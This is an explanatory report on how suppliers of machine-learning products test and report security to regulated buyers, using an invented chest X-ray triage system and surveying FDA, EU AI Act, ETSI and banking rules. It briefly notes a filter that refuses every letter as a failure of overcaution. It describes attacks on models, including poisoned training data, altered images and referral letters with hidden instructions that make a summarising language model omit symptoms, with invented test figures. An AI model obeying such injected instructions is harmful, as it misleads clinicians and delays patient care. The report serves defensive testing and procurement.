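# Supplier testing of machine-learning systems for regulated use: attacks, control effectiveness, limits and synthetic data

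## Suppliers, regulated buyers and machine-learning security

Supplier testing of machine-learning systems is the testing that a developer or seller carries out and reports so that a regulated organisation can decide whether to use the system. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) defines machine-learning software as software that finds patterns in data that no human explicitly programmed, and uses statistical reasoning to turn them into predictions, recommendations or decisions. Hospitals, drug manufacturers, banks and public bodies buy such software and answer to regulators for how they use it, but often cannot inspect its internal workings.

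Machine-learning security needs separate treatment because some attacks target a model's learned patterns and leave the surrounding program intact. Researchers call the study of these attacks adversarial machine learning. A hospital's usual security checks may miss these attacks completely, so the hospital relies on what the supplier reports.

### An invented example: chest X-ray triage

The example here is a chest X-ray triage system that a company sells to hospitals. The company, the product and all figures given for them are invented.

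The system contains two models. An image classifier gives each chest X-ray an urgency score between 0 and 1, and images that score above 0.7 move to the top of the radiologist's reading queue. A language model, which generates text by predicting likely next words, turns the family doctor's referral letter into a three-sentence summary beside the image. The supplier built the classifier itself but rents the language model from another company and reaches it over the internet.

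A radiologist eventually reads every image, so the typical harm is delay. An image of a collapsed lung that scores 0.2 waits behind forty routine images. If a summary leaves out "sudden breathlessness", the delay is more likely to go unnoticed.

### The parties and what each can see

The four parties that matter are the maker of the underlying model, the supplier, the buyer and the regulator. Standards bodies use other names for some of them. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, calls anyone who creates or adapts a model or system a "developer" and anyone who builds it into their own infrastructure a "system operator". Under the EU AI Act, a developer can be a "provider" and a system operator can be a "deployer".

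| Party | In the X-ray example | ETSI's term | What it can usually inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of the underlying model | The company that trained the language model | Developer | Its own training data, model and internal tests |
| Supplier | The company that sells the triage system | Developer | The whole classifier, but only the documents and outputs of the language model |
| Buyer | The hospital | System operator | Outputs on its own patients, and whatever the supplier hands over |
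| Regulator | The medical-device authority | None | The supplier's submission, and answers to its questions |

The roles can overlap. A hospital that retrains the classifier on its own images is a developer in ETSI's sense, because it has adapted a model, and may also be a provider under the Act, with the legal duties of one. ETSI defines a separate role, "data custodian", for whoever controls the permissions and integrity of the data. A hospital that contributed X-rays to the supplier's training data could be custodian of some of the data used to train the product it is buying.

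The buyer sees less partly for commercial reasons, since the data and the trained model are the supplier's main assets, and partly to protect the privacy of the patients in the training images. Security is also a legitimate reason. *Machine learning principles*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns developers that publishing too much about a model's performance, design or training data can help an attacker. If outsiders know which openly available model a product was built from, they can develop an attack on their own copy and then try it on the product. An honest supplier may therefore decline to name its language model, but outsiders can't tell whether it is protecting the product or has tested very little. However, the NCSC's advice concerns public release, so it gives a supplier much weaker grounds for refusing a hospital that has signed a confidentiality agreement.

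Sometimes the supplier does not know either. *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), advises device makers that build on someone else's general-purpose model to look into where the model came from, its version history, how often its maker updates it and how long support will last. It also advises them to assess how gaps in that information could affect safety. Even when the model's maker describes the training data, IMDRF expects that the data will typically not represent the device's intended patients. The draft also lists changes to the third-party model as one way a finished device can get worse. In the X-ray example, the language model's maker could release an update that alters the summaries without any change to the supplier's own code.

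Buyers receive only part of what the supplier knows. ETSI recommends that developers share test findings with system operators ("should"), but requires them to tell operators about threats they cannot resolve ("shall"). A hospital could therefore learn of an unresolved weakness without seeing the tests that found it.

In supply-chain guidance issued jointly with agencies from seven other countries, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) addresses the same gap from the buyer's side by listing questions to put to vendors. One question is how the vendor ensures that nobody has maliciously tampered with the training data, and another is how it verifies that a saved model is not compromised. The agencies also warn that working with third parties can leave it unclear who is responsible for what. In the X-ray example, the supplier might assume that the hospital's mail system screens referral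 letters for hostile content, while the hospital assumes that the product does.

### How a model is trained, tested and used

A computer stores a chest X-ray as a grid of brightness values. The classifier is a very long formula that takes in those values and returns the urgency score. The formula contains millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training is the process of setting them.

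The supplier starts with parameters that are more or less random and with training data: say, 200,000 old X-rays, each with a label of "urgent" or "not urgent" from a radiologist. A training program puts the images through the formula, measures how far each score lies from its label, and nudges the parameters so that the gap shrinks. It does this over and over. In symbols, write *x*ᵢ for an image, *y*ᵢ for its label (1 for urgent, 0 for not) and *f*_θ for the formula with parameters θ. Training searches for the θ that makes the average error

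(1/*N*) Σ *L*(*f*_θ(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

as small as possible over the *N* training images. *L* is the loss function, the chosen measure of error for a single image.

The classifier learns how to classify a collapsed lung from images and labels, not from a rule that someone wrote. This is why the NCSC tells developers that "your data and its labels determine the logic of your model". Anyone who collects, cleans or labels the data influences how the product behaves.

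After training, the supplier uses a second set of images, the tuning data, to choose among several trained versions and set the 0.7 threshold. It then freezes the classifier and runs it once on a third set, the test data, to find out how well it works. After testing, the model receives new, unlabelled cases, and people act on its output. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US standards institute NIST, calls this the deployment stage.

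The test data must play no part in the earlier steps. A model with millions of parameters can fit the quirks of its training images, including wrong labels, and score almost perfectly on them while doing much worse on new patients. Using the test data to choose between versions causes a subtler error. Suppose the supplier trains twenty versions, each of which truly catches 90% of urgent cases, and tries all of them on the same 200 urgent X-rays. If their errors were independent, chance alone would give the best of the twenty a measured detection rate of about 94% on average. A supplier that picked that version and accurately reported its score would still overstate its performance by about four points. The real effect is smaller because versions of one model tend to fail on the same images, and testing the chosen version on a fresh set of images removes the error.

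Training and test data can be dependent even when the files are kept in separate folders. One patient may have had five X-rays, three in the training data and two in the test data. Or most of the urgent images may come from one emergency-department scanner that leaves a faint mark in the corner. The classifier can then score well by responding to the mark, and a test set from the same scanner will not expose the problem. Independence of training and test data is the fourth of the ten principles in IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025). RAPS's *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents* (2025) notes that these principles are practically identical to a set that the US, the UK and Canada put forward in 2021. The 2021 wording, reproduced in Healthcare IT News' *FDA releases ML practice guidelines*, refers to "all potential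 sources of dependence", which is broad enough to cover both the shared patient and the shared scanner. For the X-ray product, a convincing test set would be images from two hospitals that supplied no training data.

The word "validation" in a test report can be ambiguous. Model developers often use it for the tuning step, but in medical-device regulation it means confirming with objective evidence that the product consistently meets the requirements of its intended use. If a report says a model was "validated on 5,000 images", the supplier may have used those images for the final test or to choose the model's threshold. IMDRF repeats earlier advice to avoid using the word for tuning in device work, or at least to say which meaning applies. A buyer should ask whether the images influenced any choice about the model.

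Keeping test data separate from training data also matters for security. The Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that a comparison is worthless if an attacker has tampered with the data testers use for it. If the supplier takes both the training and test data from one pool of images, an intruder who mislabels images before the split can corrupt both sets, and the classifier will then pass its test.

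### Software faults and model weaknesses

Ordinary security testing looks for faults in code, which are places where the program does something its designers did not intend, such as accepting a login without a password. A tester can find the fault, a programmer can change the line responsible, and a second test shows whether the change worked. This process depends on people knowing how the program is supposed to reach its result. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Releases New AI Security Guidance* quotes the NCSC as saying that software security "relies on understanding how a component or system works".

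A model weakness lies in the parameters rather than in a line of code. Suppose someone alters a few brightness values in an X-ray, too slightly for a radiologist to notice, and the urgency score drops from 0.9 to 0.1. The program has done its arithmetic exactly as written, and nobody can tell from reading several million parameters how the model recognizes a collapsed lung. Vassilev and colleagues cite similar demonstrations outside medicine, including altered stop signs that an image model classified as speed limit signs.

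An attacker can also add mislabelled X-rays to the training data, leaving the classifier accurate in general but wrong whenever a chosen detail appears in the image. A code review will not find this, and an accuracy test probably won't either, because none of the test images contains the detail. Accuracy is an average over ordinary cases, so a score of 95% on 10,000 ordinary X-rays is weak evidence of how the classifier will handle one that an attacker has prepared.

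Conventional software can usually keep commands and data apart, but language models can confuse them. The Record reported that in 2023 the NCSC warned of research suggesting that a language model "inherently cannot distinguish" an instruction from the material it has been given to work on. If a referral letter contains an instruction to describe the patient as stable, a model summarising the letter may follow it, even though the software that fetched the letter, passed it on and displayed the summary worked correctly.

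Such failures are also hard to recognise afterwards. IMDRF points out that a manufacturer may mistake the effects of poisoned data for natural drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as patients and equipment change. The failures are also harder to repair, because retraining can change any of the parameters and developers cannot assume that test results for the old version still apply. ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and repeat the security testing.

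The X-ray product still needs conventional testing because it has logins, servers and libraries from other companies. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a 2024 case in which attackers compromised a published AI library, a familiar type of software attack, and its users unknowingly installed cryptocurrency-mining malware. Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems* summarises the NCSC's position that standard controls remain the foundation, but that weaknesses specific to machine learning often need dedicated measures, many of which are neither mature nor widely deployed. A clean penetration test, in which hired testers try and fail to break into the servers, is evidence that the servers are secure, but it doesn't show how the system responds to a strange X-ray submitted through the normal route.

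Modern cryptography often uses methods whose security mathematicians can prove under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues write that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms. Reports on their weaknesses therefore have to rest on experiment. Developers adopt most defences because they appear to work in practice, and a new attack may defeat them, so a supplier's claim that a control works covers only the attacks the supplier tried.

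### From attack to remaining risk

Such a claim is useful only if the test report connects the attack, the control, the test, the result and the remaining risk. The example below shows one way to do this for the letter summaries, again with invented figures.

The attack is a referral letter with hidden instructions for the language model to leave out a symptom. The supplier assumes an attacker who can get a letter into the hospital's system but has no access to the product. As a control, it adds a filter that removes text a human reader would not see. It runs 400 letters with planted instructions through one fixed version of the product, first with the filter off and then with it on. The symptom disappears from 120 summaries without the filter (30%) and from 12 with it (3%). The remaining risk is the 3% of attacks that still work, plus any the test left out, such as instructions in plain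 sight or letters that arrive as scanned pictures.

Each link depends on the one before it. If the supplier had reported only the 3%, a hospital could not tell whether the filter had achieved anything, since the attack might have failed 97% of the time without it. Without a description of the attacker, the hospital could not judge whether the test resembled its own situation, where any clinic in the region might be able to send a letter. A statement such as "we regularly red-team our models and encrypt all data" gives no test results and doesn't identify the attack that encryption is meant to stop. Red teaming means having people play the attacker, and IMDRF values it partly as a way of checking that existing controls work. A buyer learns almost nothing from hearing that it took place without also seeing the findings.

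ETSI states that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even after developers and operators have applied their controls, so suppliers should not leave the last link blank or write "none". Under IMDRF's framework, a manufacturer has to show that the clinical benefits outweigh the remaining risk. How much the 3% matters depends on things outside the model. The NCSC advises designers to ask what would happen to the wider system if the model's error rate suddenly rose, and how anyone would notice, since the model cannot be relied on to report it. If a hospital's radiologists open the original letter before every reading, a doctored summary delays them by a few seconds. If they have stopped opening the letters because the summaries are usually good, the same 3% can delay care for a patient who needs attention within the hour. The supplier cannot tell from its own tests which kind of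 hospital it is selling to.

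## What regulators and standards ask suppliers to report

The documents on what suppliers should report differ in legal force. Statutes and regulations are binding, while regulators' guidance describes the evidence officials expect, and a supplier may use another approach that satisfies the law. Standards are voluntary until a law or contract refers to them. Several of the documents that deal most directly with attacks on models are still drafts, so a buyer can draw questions from them but cannot cite them as obligations.

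Reporting requirements also differ in who receives the information. A regulator may get complete test reports while the hospital that bought the product gets an instruction manual.

### Medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale in the United States. Section XII of its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) lists the security evidence that makers of AI devices should include in a marketing submission, the application for permission to sell a device. The X-ray supplier from the earlier example might respond as follows.

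| What the FDA asks for | What the X-ray supplier might file |
|---|---|
| Additions to the risk report, threat model, risk assessment and labelling wherever AI raises new security issues | An entry for referral letters with hidden instructions, including who could send one |
| An explanation of how the security tests suit the model's risks, with fuzz testing and penetration testing as the minimum | Results of both tests, plus tests with altered X-rays and doctored letters |
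| A "security use case view", meaning a diagram and text that show how a function works and where an attack could harm patients | The path of a letter from the clinic to the summary on the radiologist's screen |
| Controls on vulnerable data, including access controls, any encryption and the removal of identifying details | Who can open or relabel the training images, and how the supplier removes patients' names |

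Fuzz testing feeds a program malformed input, such as a corrupt image file, to see whether it crashes or misbehaves. It mostly finds faults in code. An X-ray with a few altered brightness values is still a valid file, so a fuzz test would not normally flag it, and a penetration test may not include one. A supplier that ran only the two minimum tests would struggle to explain how they suit the risks of an image classifier. That explanation is therefore more useful to a reviewer than confirmation that both tests took place.

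The FDA also suggests controls for different kinds of attack and asks suppliers to explain the trade-offs. Adversarial training, which adds attack examples to the training data, can make a model harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary cases. Differential privacy limits how much any one patient's record can influence a model, and it can also reduce accuracy. Suppose adversarial training cuts the success rate of altered X-rays from 60% to 20%, but also cuts the share of ordinary urgent cases the classifier catches from 90% to 87%. A hospital with 1,000 urgent cases a year would see about 30 more of them left in the routine queue. It might still want the control, but it needs both pairs of numbers to decide.

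Some of the controls the FDA suggests fit their attacks loosely. For forged data that introduces bias or overfitting, its examples include watermarking and secure multi-party computation. A watermark is a hidden mark in a model that may help a supplier show that someone copied it, but it doesn't keep forged images out of the training data. Secure multi-party computation lets several hospitals train a model together without showing each other their records, which could make forged records harder to notice. A supplier that adopts a control from the FDA's examples still needs to test it, but the FDA doesn't ask in Section XII for attack success rates with and without each control.

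In other sections of the draft, which cover performance testing, the FDA asks for a study plan with pass criteria fixed in advance, an account of how the supplier kept test data away from the model's developers, and reasons for any departure from the plan. It also asks for results by patient group, clinical site and equipment, which could reveal that a classifier works well on only one brand of scanner.

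For fiscal year 2026, the FDA put the final version of the draft on its "B-list" of documents to publish if resources permit. Taylor reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) that in October 2026 the agency made it a top priority for the following twelve months. No final version had appeared by early December. The final version would still not be compulsory, because "should" in FDA guidance means a recommendation.

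### Security rules for every software device

A second FDA document, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), is already final and covers devices with or without AI. It is also guidance, but it explains how manufacturers can meet binding duties. The FDA issued this edition on 3 February 2026, after a change in the quality rules for device makers. Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR*, reported that the FDA had replaced references to the old quality regulation with references to the new one. The new regulation incorporates ISO 13485, an international standard that requires manufacturers to have procedures for checking that a design meets its requirements. The FDA recommends that those checks include security testing.

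The FDA wants evidence that the manufacturer has built in security controls and that they work against the threats in the manufacturer's own threat model. This is closer to a request for control effectiveness than anything in Section XII of the AI draft. For the X-ray product, it would support asking how often the filter stops hidden instructions in letters. However, because the manufacturer writes the threat model, it can leave out doctored letters, show that every listed control works, and report nothing about such letters.

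The FDA says penetration test reports should state the testers' independence and expertise, and the scope, duration, methods and findings of the testing. These details let a reviewer distinguish two days of testing by the developers' colleagues from six weeks by an outside firm, even if both end with "no critical findings". If a third party did the testing, the manufacturer should submit the original report, which prevents it from passing on only a favourable summary. The manufacturer should also explain why it has left any finding unfixed. If it plans to fix a problem in a later release, it should give the expected date and state whether devices sold in the meantime will receive the fix. Testing should continue after release at intervals that match the risk, for example once a year.

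Suppliers also need to judge the importance of security findings differently from that of ordinary software defects. A manufacturer may reasonably leave a defect alone if it is unlikely to occur, but the FDA points out that it may need fixing anyway if someone can exploit it. The same reasoning applies to models, because an arrangement of pixels that would occur by chance once in ten million X-rays can occur every day if an attacker knows how to produce it.

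The submission should also contain a "multi-patient harm view", which describes how the manufacturer has prepared for an attack that affects many patients at once. If the X-ray supplier runs one copy of the classifier on its own servers for fifty hospitals, an attacker who replaces that copy changes the reading order in all fifty.

The binding requirements are in section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which applies to manufacturers that submit a "cyber device", meaning one that contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to cyber threats. Manufacturers must give the FDA a plan for finding and addressing vulnerabilities after sale, maintain processes that provide reasonable assurance of security, and supply a list of software components, called a software bill of materials. They must release updates for known unacceptable vulnerabilities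 on a regular, justified cycle, and fix critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible.

Manufacturers of devices that hospitals keep offline can also expect questions. The FDA interprets "ability to connect to the internet" to include unintended connections and counts Bluetooth, Ethernet and USB ports, so a device that a technician plugs into a laptop once a year qualifies. The guidance applies more broadly than section 524B and also covers software devices with no network connection. This wide scope makes sense for machine learning because a poisoned classifier gives the same wrong scores whether or not its computer is connected to a network.

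These duties suit program faults better than model weaknesses. A hospital can learn from a list of components that the product contains a library with a known flaw, but not who labelled the training images. The FDA describes a security update as an action that modifies device code, which fits replacing a vulnerable library more easily than retraining a model.

### What American hospitals receive

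Most of this evidence goes to the FDA. The FDA recommends giving users security information in the labelling, which includes manuals and online instructions. Its examples, none of which is a test result, include network ports, recommended firewall settings, the list of software components, backup procedures and the date on which security support ends. US law treats a device as misbranded if its labelling is false or misleading, so a supplier may be free to omit attack success rates from its manual but not to print misleading ones. A hospital that wants the penetration test report will usually have to ask for it in the contract, and it can reasonably ask for the original report that went to the FDA. The AI draft adds a public summary, which a later section covers.

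After sale, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA. Whether they must also have a plan for monitoring the model's performance depends on how the device reached the market. The FDA generally does not require a plan under the common 510(k) route, where a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. It may require one for a new type of device, and it may make one a condition of approval for devices that go through its most demanding review. The FDA also generally does not check compliance with the quality rules when it reviews a 510(k) submission. A hospital cannot therefore take 510(k) clearance as proof that officials have examined how the supplier watches for attacks.

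Outside the United States, the IMDRF draft framework of April 2026 covers similar topics. It gives advice on third-party models and on weighing remaining risk against clinical benefit, but this advice has no legal force of its own. The forum's member regulators decide whether to adopt the final text.

### The FDA's questions about generative devices

The language model that summarises letters is harder to test before sale than the classifier in the X-ray example, because it can produce any text, while the classifier produces one number. On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how it should regulate devices that contain language models. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is not draft guidance, and it does not propose a policy or tell manufacturers what evidence to submit. It also leaves open whether the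 FDA would need new legal powers.

According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary of the paper, the manufacturer must evaluate the finished device and not just the model inside it. This principle already matters to suppliers that rent a model. The X-ray supplier could not submit the language model maker's safety results in place of its own, because that model would have been tested without the supplier's instructions, letter filter or patients.

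The FDA is considering an assessment for generative AI devices that resembles the way doctors qualify, with tests of knowledge and behaviour followed by confirmation in clinical conditions. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares device submissions, lists ten elements that the tests could cover. One is whether a device keeps to its intended task, which testers would check by trying prompt injection and other manipulative inputs. A device would also fail if it refused too much. Otherwise, a filter that blocked every letter would look effective because it stopped every attack, even though it left the radiologist with no summaries.

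Clinical confirmation could range from a test on old patient records to a prospective study. It could include "shadow deployment", in which the device runs alongside real work but staff do not see its output. A shadow trial of the letter summaries would show how the hospital's own abbreviations and scanning errors affect them. It would show little about attacks unless testers added doctored letters.

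The FDA also asks whether qualified third parties could run benchmarks, keep the evaluation data or judge the answers, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A shared benchmark would let a hospital compare products, which it can't do when every supplier writes its own test. However, a published benchmark can end up in a model's training data, a problem that Innolitics reports the FDA has raised. Innolitics also reports that the FDA expects the judges of open-ended answers to be independent of both the supplier and the model's maker, even when the judge is a language model. The X-ray supplier would not meet that expectation if it graded its summaries with the same rented model that wrote them.

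The FDA asks in the paper whether it could accept more uncertainty when it authorises a device if the manufacturer then monitored the device closely. This may be the paper's most disputed idea. Innolitics, which proposed such a trade to the FDA in 2024, argues that a study before sale tests one version of a model on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. It also argues that the cost of such studies can bankrupt small companies.

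That argument is stronger for gradual loss of accuracy than for attacks. Suppose one referral letter in 100,000 contains hidden instructions and clinicians check 500 randomly chosen summaries a month. They would come across one attack about every 17 years on average. Running a fixed set of attack tests every night would be far more informative, because the testers supply the attacks, but it could find only the kinds of attack in the set.

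Repeated testing could also reveal an unannounced change to the rented model. The FDA asks how manufacturers should detect such changes, and Covington notes that the options include contracts and technical controls. Another option is a "master file", in which the model's maker gives the FDA confidential information that suppliers can refer to in their own submissions. Innolitics lists what the FDA has in mind for the file, including the origin of the training data, known failures in healthcare and commitments to announce updates. Filing would be voluntary, and the FDA recognises that model makers have little incentive to disclose. The hospital would not see even a complete file, and the supplier might not either.

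The FDA had received more than 500 comments by November 2026, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Covington expected formal policy to take several months or years, because the main guidance on AI devices came years after the FDA's first discussion paper on them in 2019. Taylor reported that the agency has since named draft guidance on generative AI as a priority for fiscal 2027, so a first draft could arrive by the end of September 2027. For now, the current paper is useful to a hospital mainly as a set of questions for suppliers of language-model products.

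### The EU AI Act

The European Union has put its reporting duties in a law, the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689). Its main duties apply to providers of "high-risk" systems. These include AI in medical devices that need an outside conformity check, systems that assess people's creditworthiness and systems that public bodies use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Unlike most security laws, it names attacks on models. Where appropriate, providers must have measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. The article sets no maximum attack success rate, so each provider has to justify the level it considers appropriate, and an authority can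 disagree.

The evidence goes into two documents. The first is the technical documentation, which Article 11 requires the provider to write before sale and keep up to date. Annex IV specifies its contents, which include test procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, measures of accuracy and robustness, cybersecurity measures, and test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. The documentation is for the authorities and for notified bodies (the organisations that check certain products before sale), and Article 11 does not give hospitals a right to read it.

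The instructions for use that the hospital receives under Article 13 must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that users can expect, along with any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect those levels. In the X-ray example, the supplier could hardly state the tested level of security without mentioning its results on doctored letters. If the filter cannot read letters that arrive as scanned pictures, the supplier would need to disclose that too. Article 13 is therefore the better basis for a buyer's request, although it does not require the supplier to provide the underlying test reports.

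Article 25 requires a provider and any company that supplies it with a model, tool or service to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. Free and open-source components are exempt, unless they are general-purpose models. The X-ray supplier could use this article to seek test information from the maker of its language model. The article also protects trade secrets, so the two companies may still disagree about how much detail is necessary. A hospital can become a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it.

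In the original Act, the duties applied from 2 August 2026 to the listed uses, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council reportedly agreed on the later dates in May 2026. A supplier's compliance plan should cite the current consolidated text, since plans from before 2026 are likely to contain the old dates.

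### European standards

The Act leaves technical detail to standards. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing prEN 18282 to explain how a provider can meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The letters "pr" mark it as a draft. Its public enquiry, in which national standards bodies collect comments, ran to July 2026, and the drafters must deal with those comments before publishing a final text. If the Commission then cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it will be presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Until then, a supplier that advertises conformity with prEN 18282 is claiming only that it follows a draft, which gives it no such presumption.

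ETSI's baseline standard for AI systems generally, EN 304 223, is finished. It is voluntary, but a buyer can make it binding by writing it into a contract. Meeting it does not give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The standard requires developers to test every model or system before release, and operators to test the system before putting it into use, with the developer's support. Both should use independent security testers with relevant skills. For the X-ray system, those testers need to know how to attack image classifiers and language models, and an ordinary penetration testing firm may not employ anyone who does.

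ETSI's companion document, TS 104 216, covers how to assess conformance to the standard. Because ETSI only recommends sharing test findings and using independent testers, a supplier could meet every mandatory provision while using its own staff to test the product and not sharing the findings. A hospital can prevent this by adding a line to the contract that makes both recommendations requirements.

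### Medicines manufacturing

In July 2025 the European Commission published a draft Annex 22, on artificial intelligence, to the EU's good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules for drug manufacturers. It would cover machine-learning models in critical uses, where an error could directly affect patients, product quality or the reliability of records. A typical case would be a purchased camera system that rejects cracked vials.

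The draft allows only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. It rules out generative models for critical tasks. For other tasks, qualified staff would have to make sure a generative model's output is suitable. This narrow scope avoids many of the problems the FDA is now asking about, but it also excludes many current products.

Within that scope, the manufacturer must define the intended use, including the variations and limitations of the input data, and set acceptance criteria before testing begins. The model must do at least as well as the process it replaces. Staff must control access to the test data so that nobody can use it to train the model, and they must document and justify any departure from the test plan. A model that makes decisions should be able to return "undecided" when its confidence is low. An undecided result from the vial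 camera would send the vial to a human inspector.

These duties fall on the drug manufacturer even when another company built and tested the model. The manufacturer has to hold and review the documentation, so a supplier that refuses to provide it could not sell its model for critical uses. The draft contains little about attacks, however. Annex 11, which covers computerised systems in general, deals with computer security in GMP, and a supplier could pass the proposed accuracy tests without ever trying an altered image.

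Annex 22 is still a draft and is not yet binding. The European Medicines Agency reconsidered it at a workshop in 2026, and its scope and wording could change before adoption. A drug manufacturer can still use the draft's testing provisions in its contracts, because they make sense whether or not the annex is adopted.

### Banks

Bank supervisors regulate the bank and leave it to get what it needs from the supplier. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, published guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7. They told banks to include bought-in models in their normal checks, even when the vendor would not reveal the code. Vendors were to supply test results, evidence about the design, and a clear account of limitations and assumptions. Banks were then to compare the model's outputs with outcomes for their own customers,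 and prepare in case the vendor stopped supporting it.

US agencies reportedly replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026 with revised guidance that excludes generative and agentic AI. A bank using a language model may therefore have to rely on its general duties to manage risk and oversee its suppliers. A supplier that still offers "SR 11-7 compliance" should explain which current guidance it checked its product against.

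The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's (PRA) supervisory statement SS1/23 has applied since May 2024 to banks that use their own approved models to calculate capital. The PRA expects these banks to hold vendor models to the same standards as models they build themselves. A bank that can't inspect how a vendor's model works therefore needs either more evidence from the vendor or tighter restrictions on how it uses the model. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed AI risk guidelines that would cover financial institutions generally, including their use of third-party AI.

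Model-risk rules grew out of concern about wrong calculations and unsuitable uses, so they cover a model's limits much more thoroughly than attacks on it. A fraud-detection model may pass a bank's validation on last year's transactions and still be easy for a criminal to evade by splitting payments, so the bank has to ask about evasion itself.

### What each instrument covers

The table compares the instruments with the most specific reporting provisions. "Control results" means evidence of how well a security control works.

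| Instrument and status | Attacks | Tests | Control results | Limits | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft on AI devices (draft guidance) | Seven example risks | Fuzz and penetration tests at least, with reasons why the tests suit the model | Trade-offs with performance, but no attack success rates | Results by patient group, site and equipment | Repeatability studies may use simulated data |
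| FDA cybersecurity guidance (final, recommends) and section 524B (binding) | Those in the manufacturer's threat model | Vulnerability and penetration tests, with original outside reports | Evidence that controls work against the listed threats | Unfixed findings and end of support | Nothing specific |
| FDA paper on generative devices (discussion only) | Prompt injection and other manipulative inputs | Benchmarks, then clinical confirmation | Resistance to manipulation, with excessive refusal as a failure | Whether the device recognises uncertainty | Possible supplement to scarce patient data |
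| EU AI Act (binding from its application dates) | Poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws | Signed and dated reports for authorities | Description of measures and the tested level of security | Circumstances that affect accuracy, robustness or security, disclosed to buyers | Mentioned in connection with bias checks |
| ETSI EN 304 223 (voluntary) | Threats specific to AI | Before release and before use, preferably by independent testers | Findings that developers should share | Unresolved threats that developers must disclose | Nothing specific |
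| Draft GMP Annex 22 (draft) | Little, since security belongs to Annex 11 | Preset criteria and independent test data | Nothing specific | Intended use, input limitations and low-confidence cases | Discouraged for testing unless fully justified |
| Bank model-risk guidance (supervisory expectations) | Little | Vendor's results and the bank's own validation | Nothing specific | Assumptions and limitations | Nothing specific |

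## How to describe an attack on a machine-learning system

An attack vector is a route by which an attacker can make a machine-learning system fail or reveal information. In the chest X-ray example, the referral letter is one. Test reports often use the term interchangeably with vulnerability, threat, failure mode or harm. A supplier that confuses these terms can appear to have tested a risk when it has only named it.

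| Term | Meaning | In the X-ray example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | The route an attacker uses | A referral letter that the product passes to the language model |
| Vulnerability | The weakness that makes the route work | The language model cannot reliably tell instructions from the text it summarises |
| Threat | Someone who might use the route, and why | A former clinic employee who wants to disrupt the hospital |
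| Failure mode | The way the system goes wrong | The summary leaves out "sudden breathlessness" |
| Harm | What then happens to people | A patient with a collapsed lung waits longer |

One failure mode can have several causes. The language model might leave out a symptom because it followed a hidden instruction or because it made a mistake with a long letter. A hospital that counts omissions in ordinary summaries learns how often the failure occurs, but not whether an attacker can cause it at will. A supplier can also close a vector without fixing the vulnerability. If the hospital accepts letters only from registered clinics, strangers can no longer submit them, but the model is still just as likely to follow a hidden instruction, and someone who takes over a clinic's email account can still send one.

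### What a description should contain

A threat model is the set of assumptions a test makes about the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources. A usable description of an attack includes the threat model, the component under attack, the stage of the system's life cycle and the consequence.

The target component could be the training images, their labels, the parameters, the incoming letters or the link that carries the score to the reading queue. The stage at which the attack happens determines who can defend against it and how far the damage spreads. *Cybersecurity Risk Analysis for Medical Devices in the Era of Evolving Technologies* (Chase, Christey Coley and colleagues, 2026) separates attacks during development, such as altered training data, from attacks during use. Tampering with the X-ray supplier's training data affects every hospital that buys the version trained on it,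 and no hospital can see the tampering. An altered X-ray affects one queue, and the hospital may be able to check where the image came from.

Vassilev and colleagues group attackers' goals into wrong outputs (integrity), loss of service (availability) and disclosure of information (privacy). For generative models they add misuse (getting round the owner's restrictions). A test needs a narrower goal than any of these, so that testers can count successes. For example, they can count how often an urgent image's score falls below 0.7, whereas "fooling the classifier" is too vague to count.

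An attacker with full knowledge of the model mounts a "white-box" attack, and one who sees only its outputs mounts a "black-box" attack. Most real attackers probably know something in between. White-box tests are useful even if no outsider has full knowledge, because they show how the system performs in the worst case. Attackers can also learn from published details. *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI from the American non-profit MITRE, includes searches of journals and company blogs for a model's design.

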